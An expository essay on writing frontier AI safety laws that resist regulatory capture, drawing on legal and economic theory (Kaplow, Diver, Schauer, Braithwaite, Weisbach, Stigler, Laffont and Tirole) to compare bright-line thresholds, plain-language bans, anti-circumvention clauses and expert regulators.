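# Writing AI safety rules that resist regulatory capture: thresholds, plain bans and technical expertise in regulators

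## What regulatory capture is and where a safety rule can be weakened

Regulatory capture happens when a rule, or the body that enforces it, shifts towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from those of the public. Companies may cause this shift deliberately, but it can also happen by habit, when officials who deal with the same firms every week slowly adopt those firms' view of what is reasonable. Political scientists and economists developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, largely from American cases such as railways and broadcasting. It now comes up in many debates over laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies build at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

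*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, an information gap between companies and regulators, and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, and frontier AI meets all of them. For example, an agency that wants to know what an unreleased model can do will usually have to ask the company that built it.

### Capture, lobbying and useful advice

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say an industry has captured a regulation when, through its own intent and action, it directs that regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards its own, either in the text of the law or in the way officials apply it. Under this strict definition, a single favourable ruling is not enough to show capture. Proof that the industry profits is not enough either, because every regulation moves money to somebody. Carpenter and Moss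 also object to the older literature's repeated use of an 1892 letter as proof of capture, because the letter is one interested man's prediction and doesn't show how the Interstate Commerce Commission later acted. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the Commission alone, since with age it would come round to the railroads' view.

The requirement of intent is debatable, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may lead them to miss real cases. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes American bank regulators whom the industry seems to have convinced, before the crisis of 2007–2009, that deregulation served the public. People lean towards the opinions of those they identify with or admire, and an industry can benefit from that without paying anyone. Drafters of a safety rule have good reason to use the wider definition of capture,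 which includes habit, because the rule has to work under honest but badly informed officials as well as calculating ones. Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, treats bribes, threats and promised jobs separately, as corruption.

Ordinary lobbying is not capture under this definition as long as it works by argument and leaves the public no worse off. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls some industry participation inevitable and desirable, since regulators need the technical knowledge. Former officials seem to agree. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, reported in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), respondents valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues also examined 2,664 public comments on possible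 US federal AI policies for signs of "information capture", in which companies gain control of an agency by burying it in technical material. They found little support for the idea that written comments alone have this effect. At equal length, business comments cited less evidence than those of other groups. This is mildly reassuring, but a count of citations in public filings misses what a company tells officials in meetings and which test results it withholds.

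Calling any of this capture requires a standard for judging the public interest. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket using the purposes written into enacted statutes. This works well for judging how an agency applies a law but badly for judging the law itself, because an industry that shaped the statute also shaped the standard. Stricter rules are not always less captured, either. In the classic cases, established firms wanted heavy regulation to keep newcomers out, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, universities and health care providers, whose business AI threatens, may also try to influence an AI regulator.

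Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when an industry has reduced the benefit of a regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would do better to abolish or replace it. They suspect that weak capture is common. If they are right, the practical question about most AI safety rules is how much protection remains after companies have influenced them.

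### Rules, standards and thresholds

A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a bright-line rule. Lawmakers set its content in advance, so applying it only requires establishing how fast the driver was going. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, contrasts it with a law that drivers go "no faster than is reasonable". That law is an open-ended standard, and a court has to decide what it means in each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is set, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard.

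The figure of 65 is also a threshold, a stated value of something measurable above which a duty or a ban applies. Lawmakers care about danger but measure speed, so the limit makes two kinds of error. It catches an alert driver doing 70 on an empty, dry road (over-inclusion) and misses a driver doing 60 in thick fog (under-inclusion).

A technical standard is a detailed specification that a standards body writes and that a law may accept as proof of compliance. For example, a toy law might require only that toys be safe, while a committee of manufacturers and laboratories decides how hard a tester must pull on a teddy bear's eye.

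Few real laws are pure rules or pure standards. Korobkin notes that a speed limit is still a rule if judges occasionally excuse a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital, but it becomes a standard if they excuse drivers often and unpredictably, even though its wording hasn't changed. Court decisions can also turn part of a standard into a rule. This happens when a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats and courts treat an earlier decision against an unheated flat as binding.

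AI law contains the same range. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against discrimination (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). That duty is an open-ended standard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a statement such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol.

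### How developers train and test a frontier model

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn a question into an answer. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the developer adjusts them again, using worked examples and reinforcement learning (which rewards successful answers), until the model follows instructions, solves problems and declines certain requests.

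FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model, not the number per second. Some lawmakers have proposed 10^26 operations as a threshold. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would take about four months to reach it.

The number of operations used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that pretraining once accounted for roughly 99 percent of the computing, while by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent. Many models also do better with more computing time for each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out.

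Somebody has to test a model to find out what it can do. Testers ask it specialist questions, try prompts meant to get past its refusals, have it carry out long tasks with software tools, or compare people who have its help with people who don't. Success on a dangerous task is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, since a more skilful tester might have got a better result.

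### One rule, four stages

A hypothetical rule might prohibit companies from releasing a model that gives serious help in making a biological weapon. This is a plain-language ban, meaning a short prohibition in ordinary words with no numerical threshold. Hardly anyone would oppose its aim, but a company that finds it inconvenient still has four opportunities to weaken it.

A rule can first be weakened during drafting. The company can propose that the ban cover only help "beyond what public sources provide", or only models above a certain FLOP count, or that it exempt models whose weights anyone may download, for the sake of research. Each amendment has a respectable reason behind it, but each leaves a gap in the ban. A researcher at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies had similarly sought a broad open-source exemption and higher compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act.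 Legislators and their staff have to answer these proposals, often with little time and no biologist to advise them.

If the sentence passes unchanged, officials must then interpret it, beginning with "release". Selling access to the public is surely a release. It is less clear whether the word covers a trial with fifty business customers, use by the company's own staff, or an update to a model already on sale. "Serious help" is harder to interpret. A company could say that summarising published papers is no more than a library does, or that advice only a trained virologist could use would make no difference to such a person. The interpretation officials choose can decide which companies are in compliance. In the related field of algorithmic bias, Curl and Rozenshtein report at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive.

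At this stage the agency's lawyers, and in the end the courts, decide what the statute means, and their reading of a single word can settle a large dispute. Kwak describes a customer who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. The case depended on whether a late fee was "interest". While it was under way, the federal agency that supervised Citibank proposed a regulation that counted late fees as interest. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and the bank won. Kwak allows that the agency may have reached its reading on purely legal grounds, so the episode cannot prove capture, but it does show how much a regulator can give an industry without changing the statute.

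A safety rule can also be weakened through the way risk is measured. For example, the company might recruit a hundred volunteers with no training in biology, give half of them the model and half a search engine, and ask them all to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. If ten succeed with the model and six without, the company can truthfully report that the difference is within the range of chance. A critic can also truthfully reply that the success rate rose by two-thirds, and that with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than twenty percentage points. Whoever set the group size therefore had much influence over the result. The choice of model version, whether its safeguards were on, and how long the volunteers had can influence the result in a similar way.

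A body can contest such a study only if it has its own specialists, money and computing power, and access to the model. Without these, even an agency acting in good faith can end up repeating the company's conclusion because it can't reach one of its own.

The last place a rule can be weakened is enforcement. The agency may believe that a model on sale breaks the ban, while the company answers that it acted in good faith, that it has since fixed the fault, that hospitals now depend on the product and that a foreign rival offers the same thing. Agency heads, prosecutors, ministers and judges have to weigh these arguments, some of them under political pressure. Much depends on when the law lets them act. Schuett and colleagues distinguish measures that come before any breach, such as a licence or a written safety case, from fines, liability and removal from the market afterwards. Doubt counts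 against release under a typical licence, because the company must prove its case before it sells anything, but it favours the company when the agency has to prove a breach to impose a fine. Removal from the market achieves little if the company has published the weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

### Three designs, and what would count as evidence for them

One response is to set a numerical threshold, which leaves officials less to interpret. A company cannot easily deny that a figure is over the threshold, but it can dispute which number was chosen and what should be counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a FLOP total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and started again. They warn that companies may use such ambiguities to keep a model just under the threshold.

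Another is to ban the conduct in plain words, as the invented rule does. Voters and journalists can understand such a ban, and they can spot an exemption in it more easily than in forty pages of definitions. But "serious" is an open-ended standard, so the ban is less of a bright line than it looks, and somebody must decide what the word covers.

Lawmakers can also give the regulator its own experts. This is urgent if they follow the advice of Schuett and colleagues, who recommend starting mostly with broad principles, closely overseeing how developers meet them, building up the regulator's capacity, and moving towards specific rules over time. Companies would have most influence over what the principles mean in the early years, when the principles would be vaguest and the regulator weakest. But specialists who trained and worked in the industry may bring its outlook with them.

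A law can combine thresholds, plain bans and technical expertise. It could use a number to decide which developers must give a public evaluator (a government body that tests AI models) access to their models, state in one sentence what no developer may release, and let the evaluator's biologists decide whether a model gives "serious help". It could also include an anti-circumvention clause, which treats conduct designed to avoid a rule as a breach of it, so that a company gains nothing by splitting one training run into two on paper.

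Whether a rule's design helps it resist capture is an empirical question that is hard to answer. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things: an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and industry action that plausibly caused much of the shift. Evidence that a design resists capture has to be just as specific. It needs a case in which companies pushed hard for weaker rules, and a rule with the design was weakened less than a comparable rule without it.

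A rule that nobody attacked doesn't test resistance to capture, and a rule's survival alone can mislead. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the American limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them, and inferred that the firms now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support would have looked the same.

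It would help to know whether companies cluster just below a threshold, and whether the harm falls along with the measured quantity. If an agency has applied a plain ban against a powerful company that objected, that is some evidence that the ban resists capture, but the evidence weakens as exceptions accumulate. For an expert regulator, the relevant evidence is a case in which its own tests contradicted the company's and the company had to change or delay the release.

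## Theory of rule-writing: when precise rules work better than general ones

Lawyers and economists were comparing precise laws (bright-line rules) with general ones (open-ended standards) long before anyone proposed to regulate AI, mostly using examples from driving, aviation and income tax. Their theories describe the drawbacks of each form and the features of an industry that favor one over the other, so the right choice for a particular safety law depends on the industry it covers.

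### The cost of writing a law and the cost of applying it

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law's content is worked out before or after people act, and this timing also determines who pays for that work. Legislators who write a rule pay for the research and arguments in advance. A standard saves them most of that expense, but every company that wants to know what the law requires of it, and every court that judges a past act, must then do some of that work itself. Because a rule costs more to write but less to apply, the choice depends heavily on how often the question comes up.

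Suppose that writing a rule costs 100 units and writing a standard costs 20, while each application costs 1 under the rule and 5 under the standard. After n applications, the rule has cost 100 + n in total and the standard 20 + 5n. The totals are equal at 20 applications, and after that the rule is cheaper. After a thousand applications, the rule has cost 1,100 and the standard 5,020. An application is any occasion on which someone works out what the law requires, including when a lawyer advises on a product that never comes before a court. Drivers and police officers on a busy road apply a speed limit 20 times within a few minutes.

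A rule has to be applied more often to justify its cost if the subject changes so fast that the rule goes out of date every year. Suppose an agency has to rewrite the rule annually at the full cost of 100, while the standard stays the same. Over five years the rule costs 500 plus 1 per application, and the standard costs 20 plus 5 per application. The break-even point rises from 20 applications to 120, or 24 a year. Six AI developers that each released four models a year would just reach it. With only three developers, the rule would cost 560 over the five years and the standard 320. But if each rewrite after the first version costs only 40, the break-even point falls to 12 applications a year, which three developers would just reach.

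Rewriting a rule every year takes staff time, but the larger problem may be that each rewrite reopens drafting and gives companies a new chance to ask for a higher threshold or another exemption.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what the law requires, which is another advantage of rules. This matters a great deal to a corner shop but much less to a frontier developer, which can pay lawyers to predict how a court would read a standard and to search a rule for gaps.

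Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, which critics of rules often confuse. A speed limit could vary with the weather, the vehicle and the hour and still be a rule, while a judge applying "reasonable speed" might consider only the road surface. Many complaints that rules are crude are really about simple laws, and legislators can address them by paying for more detail. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), a later survey, discusses tax law, where people devise schemes to get round simple commands, so a more complex law may sometimes be cheaper.

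### Three tests of a precise rule

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) divides precision into three qualities that a drafter can rarely achieve all at once. A rule is transparent if its words have a meaning that everyone in its audience accepts, accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

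Diver's main example is a 1959 American regulation that barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting a commercial airliner. The rule is clear, but it grounds many healthy pilots and may leave some unfit younger ones flying. A ban on any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the rule's purpose, but two examiners could apply it quite differently. Tables combining factors such as age, flying hours, blood pressure and eyesight might be both clear and accurate, but very hard to use. Mixing the three approaches doesn't help much. An exception for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 is vague, and one for pilots who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

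A rule's wording alone is an unreliable guide to how it scores. Diver observes that if pilots and examiners all understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60", the two versions would be equally transparent. He sketches an experiment in which researchers would give a sample of the rule's audience hypothetical cases and record how far their answers agreed with each other (transparency), how far they agreed with the policymaker's (congruence), and how long people took to answer (accessibility). Diver considers these measures expensive and imperfect, but the drafters of a ban on models that give "serious help" with a biological weapon could still run such an exercise before the law passed, with thirty invented cases and a mixed group of biologists, officials and company lawyers.

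Besides Kaplow's costs of writing and applying a rule, Diver counts evasion and the harm done when a rule catches the wrong cases. He also doubts that a simple rule stays easy to apply, because people whom it treats badly petition for waivers, and each petition raises the questions that the rule was supposed to avoid. Industries can also adapt to a rule. The American pilots' union opposed the age limit for years but dropped its opposition in 1980, saying that it had fitted salaries and pensions to retirement at 60.

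He argues that precise rules are most valuable where people can easily conceal a breach, as with the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, or where officials must decide a great many cases. Flexible rules are more valuable where misclassifying a case does serious damage. Frontier AI has features of both. Much of the relevant conduct happens inside companies' own data centres, where breaches can be easy to conceal, and this favours a precise rule. But there are few cases to decide, and a mistake in either direction could do serious damage, which favours flexibility.

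### Why every rule misfits

Diver found no wording of the pilot rule that avoided these trade-offs. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why none exists. A rule replaces its purpose, such as keeping irresponsible people from driving, with a generalisation that is easier to apply, such as a minimum age of sixteen. The rule is therefore both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, as a speed limit is. Even a rule that appears to fit its purpose perfectly can fail in a situation its writers did not imagine.

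Officials could correct these errors by asking in each case what the purpose requires, but then the rule would be only a rule of thumb. Schauer holds that a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow its generalisation even where it gives the wrong answer, and he calls such a generalisation entrenched. A police officer who enforces a limit of 55 miles per hour does not decide which speeds are unlawful or which speeding drivers to excuse. If her instructions were only to "ensure safe driving", she would decide both.

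Entrenchment would also make a bright-line rule resist capture. A company gains nothing by persuading an official that its case is special if the official has no power to make an exception. The drawback is that the official must refuse even when the company is right.

Entrenchment comes in degrees, and it may weaken faster against exceptions to a rule than against extensions of it. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant sign that reads "No dogs allowed". Admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest correction, while using the sign to keep out bears and pigs looks more like making up a new rule. He warns that this impression depends on how people weigh too much official power against too little. But if officials share that impression, companies will get exceptions more easily than the public will get extensions, and a safety rule will cover less over time without anyone amending it.

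Courts can also undo a rule's entrenchment. In 1927 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes tried to turn the duty of care at railway crossings into a fixed rule that drivers must stop and look. In 1934 Benjamin Cardozo responded by describing situations in which following that rule would be foolish. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), a primer for law students, suggests that Holmes could have called these exceptions and kept his rule for its predictability, and that the debate could have continued well beyond that.

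### Braithwaite's argument for principles

Kaplow, Diver and Schauer all accept that a precise rule at least lets people know what is required of them. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian scholar John Braithwaite agrees that rules give more certainty when the activity is simple and stable and little money depends on it. But he argues that principles give more certainty than detailed rules when the activity is complex and changing and the stakes are large. His principles are broad binding duties, so they are open-ended standards.

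His reason is that each new rule supplies more material for avoidance. For example, a law might require safety tests before a developer "releases a model to the public". A developer opens a "preview" to anyone who registers and says that this isn't a release. The regulator adds a clause that treats any preview with more than 10,000 users as a release. The developer then runs ten previews of 9,000 users each through separate subsidiaries, so the regulator defines related companies, with an exception for genuine joint ventures. Each amendment is clear on its own, but together they give the developer's lawyers more wording to exploit than the original law did, and an exception in one clause may defeat a definition in another. A general duty to keep untested models out of the public's hands would have given them much less to exploit.

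The certainty Braithwaite has in mind could be the developer's or the public's. At every step of this example, the developer could be fairly sure that it was complying, but the public became less sure of its protection. A company may therefore sincerely ask for clearer rules that make everyone else less safe.

Diver's remark about "unreasonable risk" exposes a weakness in Braithwaite's argument. A principle gives certainty only if the people who apply it understand it in much the same way, and Braithwaite relies on continuing discussion between regulators and companies to build that understanding. In a fast-moving field, the understanding may be out of date before it has settled, and specialists still disagree about what counts as serious help with a weapon. Officials can also absorb an industry's outlook during such discussions, as Kwak describes among bank regulators.

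### Anti-abuse standards in tax, and the case for anti-circumvention clauses

David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, would keep the precise rules and add a standard to protect them. He argues that tax rules get rare transactions wrong because writing a correct rule for each would cost more than the tax at stake. Leaving these errors in place is sensible only while the transactions stay rare, and taxpayers look for transactions that the rules undertax. Once an adviser finds one and starts selling it, it is no longer rare. A legislature that relies on rules alone must then either lose the revenue or write a provision for each such transaction.

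An anti-abuse standard lets the authorities tax such a transaction according to what it really is. The rules can then stay fairly short, because their drafters needn't anticipate everything. The US Treasury took this approach in 1995 by issuing a general anti-abuse regulation for partnerships, after long experience of closing shelters one at a time. Some tax practitioners would rather make taxpayers disclose their schemes and penalise the bad ones. Weisbach replies that these measures do no harm but will hardly slow the creation of shelters unless the law also denies the tax benefit.

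The same reasoning supports including a general anti-circumvention clause in a safety law. The bright-line rule handles ordinary cases with little effort, and the standard behind it applies only to companies that arranged their conduct to escape the rule. The clause also corrects the imbalance in Schauer's restaurant example, because it expressly authorizes officials to deal with the bear. American tax law has long taken a similar approach. The government can disregard the form a taxpayer chose for a transaction, but the taxpayer normally can't.

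How much a clause deters avoidance depends on the penalty and on how likely the regulator is to enforce it. In a second invented example, complying with a rule would cost a company 10 million dollars, but for 1 million it could rearrange its product so that the rule no longer applied. Without a clause, avoidance saves the company 9 million. Suppose a clause lets a court impose the original duty and a fine of 20 million, and let p be the chance that the regulator notices, sues and wins. Avoidance then costs 1 + 30p million on average, so it is still cheaper than complying when p is below 30 percent. If the clause carries no fine, the average cost is 1 + 10p million, and avoidance is cheaper unless p is above 90 percent. A regulator that can't see what happens inside the company may never get p high enough to deter avoidance, with or without the fine.

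Judges can also weaken these clauses. Nielsen (2021), in *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, reports that American judges who keep closely to a statute's text have increasingly rejected or narrowed the anti-abuse doctrines that earlier courts developed. Their reason is that taxpayers must be able to rely on the law as written. Even judges who accept the doctrines can find them hard to apply. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, blames the doctrines' traditional form, a list of factors about the taxpayer's case that leaves out the statute itself. Some judges consider the statute anyway, and the results are inconsistent.

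Legislators can meet part of this objection by writing the clause into the statute, since a judge who follows the text must then follow the clause. Bank's *Codifying Judicial Doctrines* discusses the American government's efforts to do this against corporate tax shelters, and Congress put one of the main doctrines into the tax code in 2010. A drafter could also replace the long list of factors with a single question, such as whether the company would have acted this way without the rule. This test is still a standard, and a company can always find an engineer to say the odd arrangement had technical advantages.

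Precise rules may also become easier to avoid. *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* (Lawsky, 2024) considers the possibility that translating tax law into a formal language that computers can process would let people with little tax expertise develop and defend abusive shelters. AI companies could search a precisely worded safety rule for loopholes in a similar way, and they are unusually well equipped to do so.

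### The objection that broad principles give a weak regulator too much discretion

Braithwaite and Weisbach both rely on someone to apply the broad wording in the public's interest. A regulator may lack the staff to do this, or may have come to see things as the companies do. Schauer treats rules largely as a way to allocate power, and Gavison (1991), in *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules*, agrees that limiting power is one of their important functions. Limiting officials' power is useful when they are too friendly to an industry as well as when they are too harsh.

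Diver gives the possible example of the US Federal Communications Commission, which for thirty years awarded and renewed television licences under notoriously vague criteria. In 1969 an application for a station in a major market cost about 250,000 dollars to prepare, and between 1961 and 1978 the commission held only 17 hearings in which rivals competed for a television licence. The big networks opposed clearer criteria. Diver finds it plausible that the criteria stayed vague because established broadcasters had more influence than viewers or would-be competitors. But his evidence doesn't rule out an innocent explanation. He says himself that a formula predicts poorly which applicant will serve the public best, and in 1971 a court struck down one of the commission's attempts to clarify the criteria.

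Vague wording also suits legislators. A divided legislature can often agree on "unreasonable risk" when it cannot agree on a number, and Diver expects this especially where fewer people will later help decide what the words mean. In AI policy, those people would probably include the companies' lawyers, but perhaps not many of the campaigners who pressed for the law.

Companies can also influence precise rules. If they get their way during drafting, a precise rule locks in what they won, and even an honest regulator can't correct it. So the choice depends partly on when the industry's influence is strongest. A legislature acting in public after an accident may be harder to sway than an agency working quietly five years later, in which case the legislature should write as much detail as it can into the statute. If it legislates in a hurry from a draft that the companies supplied, a broad duty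 leaves the regulator more room to correct the problems later.

A bright-line rule with an anti-circumvention clause holds up better than a bare principle when the regulator neglects to enforce it. Even if the regulator never uses the clause, the rule still applies to everyone who hasn't taken steps to avoid it, whereas a neglected principle has very little effect. Legislators can also state a principle and require the agency to publish precise interpretations of it, so that outsiders can at least see when the agency retreats. ACUS, which advises US federal agencies on procedure, has generally favoured this sort of precision. For example, it urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to turn its case-by-case views on who must register into rules as far as it could.

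### Predictions for frontier AI

Frontier AI changes quickly, and a handful of rich, well-advised companies develop it. On Kaplow's reasoning, this favours standards wherever an agency would have to rewrite a rule every year, because each version would apply to too few cases to justify the work of writing it. Rules should work better for duties that can stay the same even when the models change completely, such as a deadline for reporting an accident or a duty to let a public evaluator test a model before release.

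If Braithwaite and Weisbach are right, companies will respond to a detailed rule by switching to similar conduct that the rule does not cover, soon after it takes effect. The regulator will then add definitions and exceptions, which will lengthen the rule without protecting anyone better. An anti-circumvention clause should reduce this switching where the regulator can investigate and the fine is large, but do little elsewhere. Schauer's account implies that exceptions will accumulate faster than extensions of the rule to new conduct.

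Whether a company prefers precise or vague rules probably depends on its circumstances. Diver's broadcasting example suggests that an established developer may welcome a vague or complicated licence if it keeps newcomers out. The same developer might want an exact rule where a vague one could expose it to large fines. A company's request for "clarity" or "flexibility" is therefore weak evidence about which kind of rule would protect the public.

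Theory cannot show how large any of these effects are. The costs of 100, 20, 1 and 5 in the first example were invented, and a cheaper rewrite removed the standard's advantage for three developers. The choice between a rule with gaps and a principle enforced by a weak regulator also depends on the size of the effects. The rule protects people better if companies can avoid a tenth of its intended effect while the regulator gives up half of the principle's, and worse if those proportions are reversed. Only evidence from real industries can show which proportions are realistic.

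## Theory of capture: why information and expertise matter

How much protection a regulator gives up depends partly on information that only it and the industry have. Early economic theories of capture paid little attention to this. They explained why companies try to influence regulation and organise better than the public, but not how an agency could favour a company for years without the legislature noticing.

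### Stigler's market for regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. Governments can force people to pay taxes and obey rules. An industry gains if officials use that power to subsidise it, keep out newcomers, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return, it can offer politicians campaign money, votes and jobs. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

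Suppose that weakening a rule would earn five companies 100 million dollars each and cost 200 million people 5 dollars each. The public would lose a billion dollars, twice what the companies would gain. But each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend an evening reading a draft regulation to save 5 dollars. Stigler took this reasoning from Mancur Olson, who had explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake.

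Part of Stigler's evidence was the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers relied heavily on trucks and tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point to an explanation that doesn't involve interest-group influence. Thinly populated states tend to have long railway hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They add that the theory fitted later events poorly, since the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade and passed environmental laws that industry opposed.

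In Stigler's account, industries mostly wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for the opposite case, in which companies get officials to weaken a rule or leave it unenforced. They note that most of the recent allegations of capture are of this kind. A company trying to avoid an AI safety rule would be attempting corrosive capture.

Stigler also hardly distinguished legislators from the officials who work under them. A legislature that wanted to protect the public could replace officials who favoured an industry, but only if it found out that they had done so.

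### Laffont and Tirole's model

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, working paper 1988, final journal version 1991) centres its theory on this ignorance. It models a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm is a monopoly whose costs Congress reimburses. It may be efficient or inefficient, and at first only the firm knows which. Congress wants the service to continue in either case, so it has to offer terms that an inefficient firm could accept. An efficient firm can then pose as inefficient and keep the difference between the payment and what it needs to cover its costs.

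The agency investigates for Congress. With some probability it obtains proof of the firm's true costs, and otherwise it learns nothing. The agency can't forge proof, but it can hide proof by reporting that it found none. Hiding proof benefits the firm only when the proof shows that the firm is efficient, because an inefficient firm has nothing to hide.

Influencing an agency is wasteful, because a bribe carries a risk of prosecution and an expensive dinner is worth less to the guest than it costs the host. If the efficient firm gains 100 when the agency keeps quiet, but spends 1.25 for every 1 that reaches the agency, it can deliver at most 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 before silence costs more than it is worth. So Congress has to make an honest report worth at least 80 more to the agency than silence. If Congress offers only 70, the firm can match that by spending 87.5 and still be 12.5 better off.

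In general, if the firm gains G from the agency's silence and must spend c to give the agency one unit of benefit, the agency's reward for honesty must be at least G/c. The reward could be a larger budget, and the penalty for silence could be an embarrassing investigation. The firm rarely offers cash either. Laffont and Tirole list the hope of future jobs, friendship, pressure through elected politicians, and the company refraining from criticising the agency in public.

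Congress can lower the reward it has to offer by making influence more expensive. If rules on gifts and meetings doubled c to 2.5, a reward of 40 would be enough. Congress can also reduce G, and Laffont and Tirole's main result is that it should. It does this by reimbursing the firm for more of what it spends, which leaves an efficient firm less to gain from posing as inefficient. If G falls from 100 to 60, the necessary reward falls from 80 to 48. But the firm then has less reason to keep its costs down, so the threat of capture raises the price the public pays for its product, even if no official ever accepts anything from the firm.

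The reward may be the smaller expense. If the agency finds proof half the time and half of all firms are efficient, Congress pays 80 in a quarter of cases, or 20 on average. Laffont and Tirole count only the damage done by raising the tax as a loss to society, because the agency gains what Congress pays. They estimate this damage at about 0.3 per dollar in the United States, or 6 on the average payment of 20.

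A public evaluator that catches a model giving serious help with a biological weapon is in a similar position to their agency. It can show Congress a successful run, which would be hard to fake. However, a frontier developer might gain billions of dollars from the evaluator's silence, and no legislature will offer a civil servant a reward that large. Raising the cost of influence and reducing what the company gains from it look more practical. Rewards also become risky when the evidence is a matter of judgement, because an agency that earned 80 for every alarming report would have a reason to exaggerate.

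In this model, the only favour the agency can do for an interest group is to hide what it knows from the legislature, so a group has influence only if it benefits from the legislature's ignorance. For example, environmentalists may want a polluting factory to produce less. Congress orders less output when it is uninformed, so both the environmentalists and the factory's owners prefer to keep it uninformed. Laffont and Tirole find that the better these environmentalists organise, the more the firm gains, as long as Congress can't do without the factory. If the environmentalists instead want the factory to install cleaner equipment, they need Congress to know the true costs, so they don't benefit from the agency hiding them.

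### Information capture and cultural capture

Officials may also fail to pass on a warning because they never found it among the documents they received. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blames this kind of information capture on American law, which requires an agency to "consider" all the comments it receives on a proposed rule but sets few limits on their length. Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure".

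If a developer responds to a proposed testing rule with 20,000 pages of technical material, an agency with four specialists, each able to read 50 pages a day carefully, needs 100 working days to read it. A campaign group with one scientist needs 400 days, so it will probably give up. The agency then hears detailed objections from one side only, and nobody outside the industry can tell it which pages matter. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist capture, and even when the company isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

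Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in comments on AI policy, and an earlier banking case also suggests that a large volume of comments is not enough. In 2003 the federal agency that supervised national banks proposed two rules to free them from some state laws. Kwak reports that the agency received more than 2,700 comment letters. Most of those that weren't form letters opposed the rules, but the agency kept the rules' central provision. Written comments may matter less when officials have already made up their minds.

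Wagner's remedies would give outsiders more influence. Courts could defer to an agency more readily when a balanced range of groups had taken part in making the rule. Agency staff could write a first draft without contact with interest groups or fear of a lawsuit. An agency could set companies against each other, giving each a reason to expose the padding in a rival's evidence. AI developers compete, but they might still cooperate to oppose a rule that would cost them all money.

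Under cultural capture, officials read the warning and sincerely conclude that it isn't serious, because they have adopted the outlook of industry people they admire or often meet. Kwak quotes the economist Willem Buiter, who said American central bankers absorbed the financial sector's outlook "as if by osmosis". A reward of 80 for honest reporting does nothing, because the officials don't believe they are hiding anything. Staff with different backgrounds, or a second team that hasn't met the company, would be more useful.

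Cultural capture is also very hard to demonstrate. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, "completely" concedes this to his critics. Any regulatory decision has several possible causes, and researchers can't easily find out, for example, how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

### A third party with full access

John Braithwaite and the American legal scholar Ian Ayres proposed a remedy for capture in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They would give a public interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat at its negotiations with the company, and the same power as the regulator to take the company to court.

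This could help because the company in the numerical example would have to silence both the agency and the group. If the group would lose 30 in donations and reputation by keeping quiet, Congress only has to make honesty worth 50 to the agency, because the company would have to spend 1.25 × (30 + 50) = 100 to silence them both. If the group would lose 80 or more, the company can't profitably buy its silence, and the agency needs no reward.

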